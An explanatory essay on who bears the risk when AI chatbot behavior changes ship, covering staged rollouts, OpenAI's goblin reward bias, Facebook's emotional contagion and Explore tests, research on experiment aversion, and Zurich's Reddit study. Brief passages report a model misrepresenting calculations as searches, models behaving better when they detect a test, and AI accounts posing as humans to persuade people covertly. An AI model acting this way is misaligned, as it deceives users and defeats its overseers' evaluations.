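# Which users should bear the risk of untested changes in AI model behavior

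## How a chatbot's behavior is changed and who meets the change first

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language, and the company that runs it can change how it answers at any time. Such a behavior change can be as large as replacing the model or as small as adding an instruction to write shorter replies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list at least six behavior changes for March 2026 alone, including three new models, an adjustment of tone and the end of one personality (the stable tone and manner in which a chatbot talks). Companies test changes before release, but tests miss some effects, and the first users of a new version bear the risk of those effects. Who those users should be depends partly on statistics and partly on the ethics of research on people.

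### One change followed to its users

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change that began with "Nerdy", a ChatGPT personality preset that few people used. OpenAI trained its models for the preset by reinforcement learning, a method that scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring kind more frequent. The reward for the Nerdy style also favored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, which OpenAI had not intended. The company found this bias in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

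After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Users complained that the model had become overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in their check. Its frequency did not alarm anyone. Use of the word grew again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and a second analysis pointed to the Nerdy preset, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The remaining third appeared in answers to people who had not selected Nerdy. During training, use of the word had increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI had also reused some model outputs as training material, which could spread the word's use further.

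OpenAI withdrew the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees who tried the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, immediately noticed its mentions of goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

People who had not opted in to the odd personality also saw its side effects. No automated test had failed, so users and employees reported the problem. A mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, but a harmful habit could spread the same way.

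### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a released AI system into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model turns a message into a reply. The system layer surrounds the model and includes the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), filters, search, tools, the computing budget for each answer, and the routing that decides which model handles a request. The surface layer is the product through which a person uses the model and the system around it. The same model can answer differently in a chatbot than through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses. A company can also substitute another model in the middle of a session.

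The Nerdy personality involved every layer, with a menu entry, a system prompt and a reward that altered the weights. Many changes involve only one layer. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through its system prompt. Earlier that month, it had shortened the thinking time of a separate model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, on two settings. It also shortened a third setting, Extended, by mistake and restored it on February 4. In April, it introduced a smaller model that takes over when people reach their usage limit and does not appear in the model menu.

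The layer where a change is made affects how fast a company can undo a mistake. It can delete a line from a system prompt within days, but the goblins came from training data, and one more model inherited them after OpenAI had found the cause. The layer also affects whether outsiders notice. Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the company does not publicly disclose. They observe that current governance frameworks concentrate on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system around it.

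Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a probable example. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports repeated tests of how far the model would endorse a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the web version gave scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later, it gave 70 to 75 every time, with no documented version change, while the API average stayed at 24.8. Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no documentation, so the cause can only be inferred.

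### The usual order of release

Companies tend to release a change to more people in steps, though they may skip steps or run several at once. They usually start with automated tests, then give the change to staff, outside testers, users who opt in, a small group of users in an A/B test, and finally everyone through a staged rollout.

Automated tests can check a changed model without exposing any users to it. Usually, a company sends the model a fixed set of prompts and grades the replies, which reveals known faults with little effort but finds little that the test's designers did not think to look for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a broader method, in which the company takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another and counts the faults. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release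 by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares such forecasts with what happened after release. Where the frequency of a fault changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's older set of difficult prompts. However, it badly underestimated one fault, "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

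Staff can notice things that no grader has been told to look for, as the goblins in GPT-5.5 showed, but they are less good at standing in for the public. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026. To make its coding assistant less wordy, the company added a line to the system prompt limiting final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and Anthropic released the change on April 16. While investigating user complaints, it ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, and it removed the line on April 20. Staff also missed another fault that spring, which made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact version that customers get.

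Outside testers, such as independent evaluators and specialists who try to provoke bad behavior, bring skills and suspicions that staff may lack. But they usually have less information because real conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that outsiders generally cannot see them. Public collections of chats are a partial substitute. OpenAI's simulation missed the true rates by an average factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 conversations from one such collection, WildChat, and by 1.75 when it used the company's own recent data.

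Users who opt in are often the first to use the new version for their own purposes. They know it is new, so they can watch for problems and stop using it. They are also likely to be more enthusiastic than the average user, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that people who never asked for the change will like it.

An A/B test randomly assigns users to two or more versions and compares what they do. Because assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the company can attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the change itself. Without such a test, the company has only complaints to rely on, and Anthropic found the early complaints it received hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

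*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of personality on Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore. In December 2025 the platform divided 9,586 newly registered users by their user IDs. For 18 days, 4,865 of them talked to a warm, engaging version and 4,721 to a neutral, concise one. The two versions used the same model and differed only in their system prompts. The warm group exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages and produced 12.3% more files. Among users who opened with social or emotional talk, the warm version raised the number of later sessions by 49.4%. The randomization makes it credible that warmth caused these increases. The main outcomes were counts of use and output, so they don't show whether the warm version was good for users.

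A staged rollout releases the change to a growing share of users and can be stopped at each step. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's version, which used shares of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50%. The small early steps limit any damage, but they measure the change's effect imprecisely. If a share *q* of users receives the new version and the rest keep the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)). The variance at 1% is about 25 times as large as at 50%, so the margin of error is about five times as wide.

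To decide whether a rollout could move to its next step, LinkedIn multiplied the relative effect on a metric by the share of traffic that the change touched and by the share of users due to receive it. The rollout could proceed if the result was below a limit. Unexpected rises counted as risks too, since some had turned out to be bad. The rule still favored speed. Xu and colleagues accepted up to a 20% chance of advancing a change that was over the limit, against 1% for holding back a safe one, reasoning that LinkedIn could identify bad experiments quickly. If there was no verdict after seven days, the rule recommended going ahead. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) similarly sizes each step by a tolerable loss, for example trips lost from no more than 1,000 users. These rules suit harms that quickly show up in business figures, but the harm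 from a chatbot's bad advice may never show up there.

Once everyone has the new version, the company sees the full range of uses, including rare ones, but no longer has a comparison group. LinkedIn sometimes kept about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more to see whether an effect lasted.

### Why some users must still be first

Better tests reduce the remaining risk but do not remove it, partly because some failures are too rare for tests to catch reliably. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. Tests written to provoke specific failures can help find rare ones, but only those that someone has thought of. Models can also often tell a test from real use, and may behave better when tested. GPT-5.2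 labeled almost all of the traditional test material as a test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Simulation largely avoids that problem, but it replays messages that people wrote to an older model, and people may ask a new model for different things. OpenAI's simulation also covers a single reply, so it cannot show how months of warmer or more flattering replies affect someone. Williams and colleagues used only data from people who let OpenAI use it to improve its models, and they left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

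A company that changed nothing would avoid new risks but leave its users with the old version's faults, because fixing a fault, such as removing the goblins, also changes the model's behavior.

### The groups a company can choose from

Companies rarely explain why a given group gets a change first, but their announcements show how they choose. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's release notes. Some concern product features rather than the model itself, but companies choose the first users for both in the same way.

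| Group | How the company picks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employees use the new version at work | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| Invited organizations | The company selects them | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 |
| Volunteers | People join a waitlist or turn on a setting | ChatGPT's Health section, January 2026 |
| Random sample | Chance decides | The 1% step at LinkedIn |
| New users | Date of registration | The personality test on Agnes AI |
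| Free users | Subscription plan | Advertisements for some US adults on the Free and Go (low-cost) plans, February 9, 2026 |
| Paying customers | Subscription plan | GPT-6 in ChatGPT's main chat, October 7, 2026, a day before Free and Go |
| One country | Location | Upgraded memory for US subscribers, June 4, 2026 |

These criteria often combine. The first people to get the upgraded memory were paying ChatGPT users in the United States. Some places also regularly wait. The initial release of Health, for example, excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Going first is not always a burden. In these examples, paying customers got the new model first and users of the cheaper plans got advertisements first, which looks more like a commercial decision than a judgment about who can best bear a risk.

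Only a random sample of all users resembles the whole user base. Randomly assigning users within a narrower group gives a valid comparison only for that group. The Agnes AI result therefore holds for newcomers but may not hold for people who have used a chatbot daily for two years.

### Consent, numbers and selection

Disputes over these tests tend to run together three questions that have separate answers.

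Whether a company may expose anyone to an untested change without informed consent depends largely on whether the risk is minimal. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by someone who knows what will be done and what the risks are. Risk is minimal when the expected harm is no greater or more likely than what people ordinarily face in daily life. Research rules, including the Common Rule for federally funded studies in the United States, sometimes allow a study without consent if its risk is minimal and it meets other conditions.

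Testing a change on the smallest group of users is not always the safest choice. Xu and colleagues describe a change that lowers revenue by 1%, an effect too small to detect with 10% of users even after two weeks. That test causes more person-days of exposure to the fault than a two-day test with 50% of users, which does detect it.

Fair selection of test subjects means choosing people for reasons connected with the test's purpose and sharing its burdens and benefits justly, rather than taking whoever is easiest to reach or least able to object. A random draw can meet this standard and still include people who never agreed to take part. Fully informed volunteers have agreed, but there may be far too few of them to reveal a harm. New users are a convenient choice because they have no earlier version to miss, but their inexperience also makes them less likely to notice when a chatbot is behaving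 oddly.

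## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment and the dispute over consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw on its site to learn whether emotions spread between friends through text. It chose these people at random and did not ask their permission. The experiment became widely known in June 2014, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, by Adam Kramer of Facebook with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, both at Cornell University at the time of the study.

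The experiment caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had not consented to anything beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Facebook had selected the users at random, but this did not protect it from either complaint.

### What Facebook changed

Facebook's News Feed shows people their friends' posts. Friends usually write more than anyone can read, so an algorithm already decided which posts to show. The experiment added a filter for emotion. A program classified the posts without any researcher reading them. It counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words.

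Everyone who viewed Facebook in English was eligible, and the company selected participants by user ID. Kramer and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel, one that hid some positive posts and one that hid some negative ones. Each time a person loaded the feed, the filter omitted each post of the relevant kind with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the person's user ID. An omitted post could still appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed on the friend's own page. The experiments did not affect direct messages.

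Hiding posts also shortens the feed, which might affect people whatever the posts contain. Each experiment therefore had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. About 46.8% of posts contained positive words, so the smallest reduction in positive posts, 10%, removed 4.68% of a user's feed, and the matching control users lost the same share. The largest reduction, 90%, removed about 42% of the feed each time it loaded. Only 22.4% of posts contained negative words, so a 10% reduction in negative posts removed 2.24% of the feed.

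About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least one status update during the week. The researchers counted the positive and negative words in these updates, which numbered more than 3 million and contained over 122 million words. The groups had not differed in emotional expression the week before. The table shows the differences from the matching control group in percentage points of all words written. It also gives Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people vary).

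| Posts hidden | Positive words in people's own updates | Negative words in people's own updates |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 (*d* = 0.02) | Up 0.04 (*d* = 0.001) |
| Negative | Up 0.06 (*d* = 0.008) | Down 0.07 (*d* = 0.02) |

The value 0.001 should probably be 0.01. With two equal groups, *d* is roughly 2*t*/√*n*, where *t* is the test statistic and *n* is the number of people. This formula reproduces the other three values but gives 0.01 for this one (*t* = 2.71, *n* about 310,000). Either value is tiny by the usual standards.

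People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer than theirs.

### What a small average can hide

The participants wrote about 200 words each that week. Hiding positive posts lowered the share of positive words by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, which is about one fewer positive word for every five people. It also added about one negative word for every 13 people. Across the group of 155,000, this comes to roughly 30,000 fewer positive words and 12,000 more negative ones.

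Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter because of Facebook's size. They calculated that even an effect of *d* = 0.001 would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions in status updates per day in early 2013. They also suggested that the findings were important for public health because emotions are linked to physical health. These claims make it harder to argue that the experiment was too minor to require consent.

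The published averages also don't show how the effect was distributed. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone became very slightly less positive, or that 2% of people, about 3,100 in a group of 155,000, moved by a full standard deviation while nobody else changed. A person who was already depressed might react far more strongly than most, but the researchers did not screen for depression or report results for vulnerable users. Facebook acknowledged that the participants may have included minors.

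The groups analyzed add up to about 620,000 people. Nearly 70,000 other participants apparently posted nothing that week, so they had no data to average. They would include anyone the altered feed had discouraged from posting at all.

Word counts are also an uncertain guide to mood. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* reports John Grohol's criticism that the program would score "I am not happy" as both positive (for "happy") and negative (for "not"). Random assignment spreads such errors across the groups, so the errors are unlikely to have created the difference, but they make it harder to interpret. People might also have copied their friends' tone without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues replied that copying could not explain why hiding negative posts led people to write more positive words. However, effects like this, in which hiding one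 kind of post changed people's use of the opposite kind of word, were the weakest in the study.

Good Authority's *Was the Facebook emotion experiment unethical?* concludes that no one knows whether the experiment harmed anyone. Facebook never debriefed the participants about what it had done and why, and their feeds went back to normal. If someone had a bad week because of the experiment, neither that person nor Facebook would have known.

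### Consent by accepting the terms

Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in one sentence, writing that the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy and that all users had given informed consent by accepting the policy before creating an account.

The policy in force in January 2012 explained how Facebook used information about its users, but it did not contain the word "research", describe any experiment or offer a way to decline one. Even a policy that mentioned research would have covered only the analysis of what people wrote, not altering what they saw in order to change what they wrote.

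Even a study that does not require consent normally needs approval from an ethics review board, but no board assessed the risks of this one. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a collection of public statements compiled by the law professor James Grimmelmann, includes Cornell's explanation that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not user data. The university's board therefore concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that it did not need to review the study.

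Cornell described the academics' early role as "initial discussions", but the published paper listed all three authors as having designed the research. This difference matters because the design determined what would happen to the users. If university researchers could avoid review by seeing only the results, they could plan an experiment on people and leave a company to carry it out.

Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, had also been concerned about its ethics. She said the authors had indicated that their university board approved the study because Facebook filters feeds all the time. Having chaired such a board for a decade, she decided that the journal should not second-guess it. According to The Laboratorium, she also told the journalist Adrienne LaFrance that the authors' revision letter had mentioned approval for a "pre-existing dataset", meaning data that already exist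 when researchers begin to analyze them. The journal thus relied on Cornell's decision, which was based on Facebook having acted alone. Facebook had no legal duty to submit the experiment to a board.

In July 2014 PNAS attached a formal warning to the paper, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which editor-in-chief Verma noted that informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most instances under the Common Rule. The journal required adherence to that rule, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it when collecting the data. Verma stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and opting out.

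Kramer responded for Facebook in a public statement, which The Laboratorium reproduces. He stressed that the company had "very minimally" lowered the priority of a small percentage of posts, for about 1 in 2,500 users, for one week. That describes the experiment's reach across Facebook well, but not what happened to the users who lost two fifths of their feed. Kramer added that Facebook had been improving its internal reviews since 2012 and would take the reaction to the paper into account.

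*The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) also criticizes OkCupid, a dating site that told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite. Grimmelmann argues that scientific experiments on users without their consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. University researchers would typically need both to run a similar experiment. On this view, a company that can change its product at will still has the duties that come with doing research on people.

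### The A/B illusion

In 2015 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argued in *The New York Times* that much of this outrage was misguided. In *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, Meyer illustrates the argument with a chief executive who thinks her employees save too little for retirement. She suspects they would save more if the company's annual letter told them what colleagues their age were saving. Few people would mind if she sent everyone the old letter, or if she sent everyone the new one. But if she changed the letter for everyone and savings rose, she would not know whether the letter was the reason. To find out, she would have to send each version to a random half of the staff.

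Employees don't consent under any of these plans, and every letter they might get would have been acceptable as company policy. Meyer therefore sees no reason to object only to the randomized plan. She calls the tendency to do so the A/B illusion, in which people see that running a test is an exercise of power with uncertain effects but overlook that imposing an untested change on everyone is one too.

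Meyer applies this to Facebook. Researchers had disagreed for years about how News Feed affected its users. Some thought friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives, others thought gloomy posts made them gloomy, and others thought the feed had no significant effect. Only Facebook could run an experiment large enough to settle the question, and telling participants about it would have biased the result. Meyer thinks the company would arguably have been exploiting its users if it had ignored credible but conflicting evidence of harm.

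Meyer's defense covers only low-risk experiments that study how a company's own practices affect the people subject to them, and those people must stand to benefit from the answer. A company can skip consent only if asking for it would make the results invalid, not because asking is inconvenient. If a company runs a test without consent, finds something important and changes nothing, it may still owe its users an account of the results. Some practices are wrong whether or not anyone tests them. If Facebook adjusted its feed to sway an election, Meyer says, the right response would be to stop it rather than measure how well it worked.

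With these limits, Meyer and Grimmelmann agree more than their dispute suggests. Meyer favors debriefing and advance review by people with no stake in the study, and she had argued in a co-written *Nature* article that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought such review. They still disagree about whether running a low-risk test without consent is more suspect than releasing the same change to everyone untested. The law professor Ryan Calo raised a more practical worry, that some firms experiment to get more money out of their users. Meyer replied that her conditions exclude such tests. Someone outside the company would still have to check that the company had met those conditions.

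She also discusses testing an innovation on small groups before releasing it to everyone, as drug companies must, and notes that someone still has to go first. Drug trial participants almost always give informed consent, but carefully selected participants may not react as the public does, and a short trial can miss subtle or delayed effects.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

The A/B illusion is partly a psychological claim, which researchers have tested. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

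In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow standard precautions against a deadly infection. Some read that he had the precautions printed on the doctors' badges, some that he put them on posters, and some that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. The badges scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. The same pattern appeared, more weakly (average *d* = 0.44), in six of seven other settings, including genetic testing, retirement plans and self-driving cars. The seventh, a basic income policy, showed no significant difference. Healthcare workers reacted to the medical scenarios much as the public did.

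The participants' comments fit Meyer's diagnosis well. In the four experiments where the researchers classified the comments, 18% of people who rated a test complained that it lacked consent or notice. Fewer than 1% of those who rated a policy did so, although the policy was equally untested and nobody had agreed to it either. But concern about consent explains only part of the effect, since most people who rated a test did not mention it.

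Berkeley Dietvorst, Robert Mislavsky and Uri Simonsohn (2019) think the result has a simpler explanation. In *Experimentation Aversion*, they ask readers to imagine an experiment that gives people one of two desserts, one with dairy and one with peanuts. If 30% of people cannot tolerate dairy and a different 30% are allergic to peanuts, each dessert is objectionable to 30%, but the experiment is objectionable to 60%, even though nobody dislikes experiments themselves. Some of the figures from 2019 fit this pattern. In the retirement scenario, 19.4% of participants objected to each of the two policies and 36.8% objected to the experiment, which is close to the sum.

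On this argument, the fair test compares the experiment with each person's own less favored policy. The 2019 participants had each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the ratings for the less favored policy. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair up the original answers. Across seven scenarios, the less favored policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the aversion had disappeared.

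They did not reanalyze the hospital scenario or a similar one about blood pressure drugs, because they thought the descriptions were unfair to the experiment. For example, only participants who read about the experiment learned that the director had two ways to prevent deadly infections and was withholding one from each patient.

The same three researchers had run six studies of their own, reported in *Critical Condition*, in which participants judged either changes in company policy or experiments that tested those changes. When people accepted all the policies, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they rejected a policy, they rejected the experiment too, but less strongly. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn says this explains the anger at Facebook. Users disliked having their feeds made sadder,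 and in his view they would have disliked it more if Facebook had done it to everyone.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. In five studies with 1,955 participants, they had the same people rate both policies and the experiment. The table compares the average rating of each person's less favored policy with the average rating of the experiment. Its last column gives the share of people who called the experiment inappropriate but did not call either policy inappropriate.

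| Scenario | Less favored policy | Experiment | Objected only to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Self-driving cars | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

In four of the five scenarios, the experiment scored below even the less favored policy. This was true even for the retirement plans, where adding up the separate objections had seemed to fully explain opposition to the experiment. So some people do object to the experiment itself. But across the five studies, while 44% of participants ranked the experiment as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it as the best.

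Later work has not fully settled the matter. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, describes one close repetition of the earlier studies and six looser ones that varied the wording, countries and recruitment methods, with 5,200 participants in all. Mažar and her colleagues found too little evidence of a common aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the close repetition reproduced the effect perfectly. The looser ones changed many things at once, such as asking participants to rate several hospitals on six questions each, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The reply shows that the effect is real in the original scenarios, but not that it extends far beyond them.

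In *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario and the sample, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, while 6% to 35% rated it above both. Trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines met little aversion, perhaps because everyone knew that doctors did not yet know what worked. The scenarios did not mention consent, but Vogt and colleagues note that in separate work many people objected even when told that researchers would obtain it.

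These studies suggest that a sizable minority of people dislike randomized tests as such, and that the way a test is described strongly affects how many do. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the participants judged short descriptions of other people's decisions, often medical ones, rather than reacting to news that a company had experimented on them.

### When the comparison holds

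Even if people do fall for the illusion, Facebook's experiment may have been wrong. People could make their attitudes consistent by accepting more tests or by demanding more of companies that change a product for everyone at once. Meyer and colleagues allow for the second option when they write that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy.

Meyer's argument is strongest when a company is going to make a change anyway. Suppose a new version does an average harm *h* to each user per day, and without a test the company would give it to all *N* users for *D* days before noticing. The total harm would be *N* × *D* × *h*. If a test on a share *q* of users finds the problem in *t* days, the harm is *q* × *N* × *t* × *h*. A test on 1% of users that takes the same number of days does a hundredth of the harm. But if the company would otherwise have kept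 the old version, there would be no harm without the test, so all the harm to its participants is additional.

Facebook's experiment looks more like the second case. Kramer and colleagues mention no plan to hide positive posts from everybody. Without the experiment, the users who were shown fewer positive posts would have had their usual feeds, so the test did not spare them a worse alternative. What Facebook learned about a feed that was affecting people every day could still have justified the experiment, but only if that benefit outweighed a risk that users would not otherwise have faced.

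The argument fails when a company expects one version to be worse for its users. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that many ethicists would reject a trial that gives some people a treatment already known to be inferior. It is unclear whether Facebook expected one version to be worse. Outside evidence was divided, and Kramer said in a statement that, according to conventional wisdom, friends' positive posts bring people down. If that were true, hiding those posts would have helped people. But the paper's hypothesis was that people who saw fewer positive posts would become less positive. Under that hypothesis, the experiment assigned about 155,000 people to the version expected to be worse for them.

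For a chatbot, the reply works best when a company is comparing, say, two ways of organizing an answer, would happily give either to everyone, and does not know which helps more. It works badly if the company suspects that a more flattering version will keep people talking longer than is good for them and runs the test to measure how much longer they stay. Such a test fails Meyer's condition that the users exposed should stand to benefit from what the test finds. Uncertainty about how a version affects most users also does not justify testing it on people in distress if the company has good reason to think it would be dangerous for them.

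### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

University involvement does not guarantee consent either. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI models to post more than 1,700 comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posed as human users, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to read the earlier posts of the person they wanted to persuade and guess that person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

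The people who received these comments had invited arguments from other people, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after collecting their data, and the moderators informed the forum in April 2025. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments. They argued that the test would not have been realistic if people had known about it. Yet they told the model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

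Unlike in the Facebook case, an ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. According to the university, the committee called this part exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The moderators reported that the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

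Meyer's comparison does little to justify this study. Reddit was not about to introduce such accounts for everyone, so the forum's users would not have encountered them without the experiment. The researchers could cite the danger that others might secretly use AI for persuasion, but that did not make it necessary to expose these users to it without their knowledge. After the disclosure, the researchers decided not to publish their results. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and its committee announced that it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before the studies begin.

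## Testing in some countries first: Facebook's Explore Feed and Microsoft's Sydney

Testing a change in only some countries concentrates the risk on people there, whereas random selection spreads it across all of a company's users. Facebook tested a new kind of News Feed by country in 2017, and Microsoft began trying out a forerunner of its Bing chatbot in India more than two years before releasing the chatbot worldwide. In both cases, people in the test countries complained. Facebook's managers heard about the complaints within days, but the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing said after the worldwide release that he knew of no such complaints.

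### Two feeds in six countries

On October 19, 2017, Facebook split the News Feed in two for users in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia. Global Voices' *Facebook's 'Explore Feed' Experiment Is Hurting Small Businesses, NGOs, and Political Groups* (2017) reports that the main feed kept posts from friends and advertisements. Posts from pages, which news outlets, charities, businesses and political parties use, moved to a separate feed called Explore that users had to click a button to open. Pages had to pay to get back into the main feed. Explore was an optional extra elsewhere, but users in the six countries could not opt out of the split.

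Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, said that people wanted an easier way to see posts from friends and family, and that the test would show whether they preferred separate spaces for personal and public content. He did not say why Facebook had picked these countries. A reporter asked the company why for Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017), but its answer did not address conditions in any of the countries.

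An undated post on Facebook's engineering blog gives a general reason for testing in whole countries. Facebook runs most tests on a random sample of people. But some products depend on network effects, meaning that one person's experience depends on what other people have, so Facebook launches those to everyone in one market.

This reasoning partly fits Explore. If a random 1% of Slovaks had lost publishers' posts, their friends would have kept seeing and sharing the news, so the 1% would still have received much of it secondhand. Publishers would barely have noticed and would have had no reason to buy advertisements or change what they posted. A test on a random sample would therefore have missed much of what happens when everyone gets the new feed, but it could have answered Mosseri's question of whether people liked having two feeds.

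### What happened to the news

Publishers soon reported large losses. The figures below come from Nieman Lab's interviews, from The Verge's *Facebook's News Feed tests reportedly help boost fake news*, which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, and from Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook's News Feed*, which quotes Filip Struhárik, an editor at the Slovak newspaper Denník N.

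| Outlet | Country | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Soy502 | Guatemala | Traffic down 66% |
| Nómada | Guatemala | Traffic down 57% |
| Plaza Pública | Guatemala | Visits from Facebook down 48% |
| Khmerload | Cambodia | Unpaid reach on Facebook down by half |
| Página Siete | Bolivia | Total web traffic down 20% |
| Denník N | Slovakia | Readers down 3% in November and nearly 6% in December, compared with a year earlier |

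These numbers measure different things, and reach on Facebook generally fell much further than readership. In a country profile for the Reuters Institute, Simon Smith of Charles University in Prague writes that interactions with posts from Slovakia's top news sites halved overnight, with surprisingly little effect on traffic to the sites. He suggests that most of that traffic may come from friends sharing articles, which the test did not affect. Terenzani (2017) likewise found in *Slovak publishers now know better than to panic about Facebook Explore* that the biggest outlets kept their audiences. Smaller ones did worse, and Struhárik reported that some lost tens of percentage points.

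All of these compare one period with another, so they mix the effect of Explore with everything else that changed. Plaza Pública's director, Enrique Naveda, said political turmoil in Guatemala had made the preceding weeks highly unusual, so he used a typical week as his baseline instead. Struhárik noted that Facebook was losing ground to Google everywhere as a source of readers. Facebook could have isolated Explore's effect by leaving some users or regions in each country on the old feed, but if it did, it published no results.

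The test also affected people who had never heard of these outlets. According to The Verge, a false story spread in Slovakia about a Muslim man who warned a stranger of a coming terrorist attack. The police published a denial, but it did not appear in people's main feeds because it came from an official account. Nieman Lab's *What (if anything) do Facebook's News Feed changes mean for fake news?* (2018) reproduces Struhárik's charts of interactions in Slovakia, where pages publishing fake news recovered quickly from the change and mainstream sites did not. During Bolivia's judicial elections in December, one widely shared post gave voters false instructions for marking their ballots. False posts also circulate without Explore, so the Bolivian example illustrates the risk but is weak evidence of the test's effects. The Slovak charts are better evidence, though they cover only one country and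 have no comparison group.

Cambodia was approaching a national election, and its ruling party faced accusations of silencing the opposition and independent media. Most Cambodians got their news from Facebook. One Cambodian editor said that users thought the site had removed politics altogether.

### Dojčinović's protest and the end of the test

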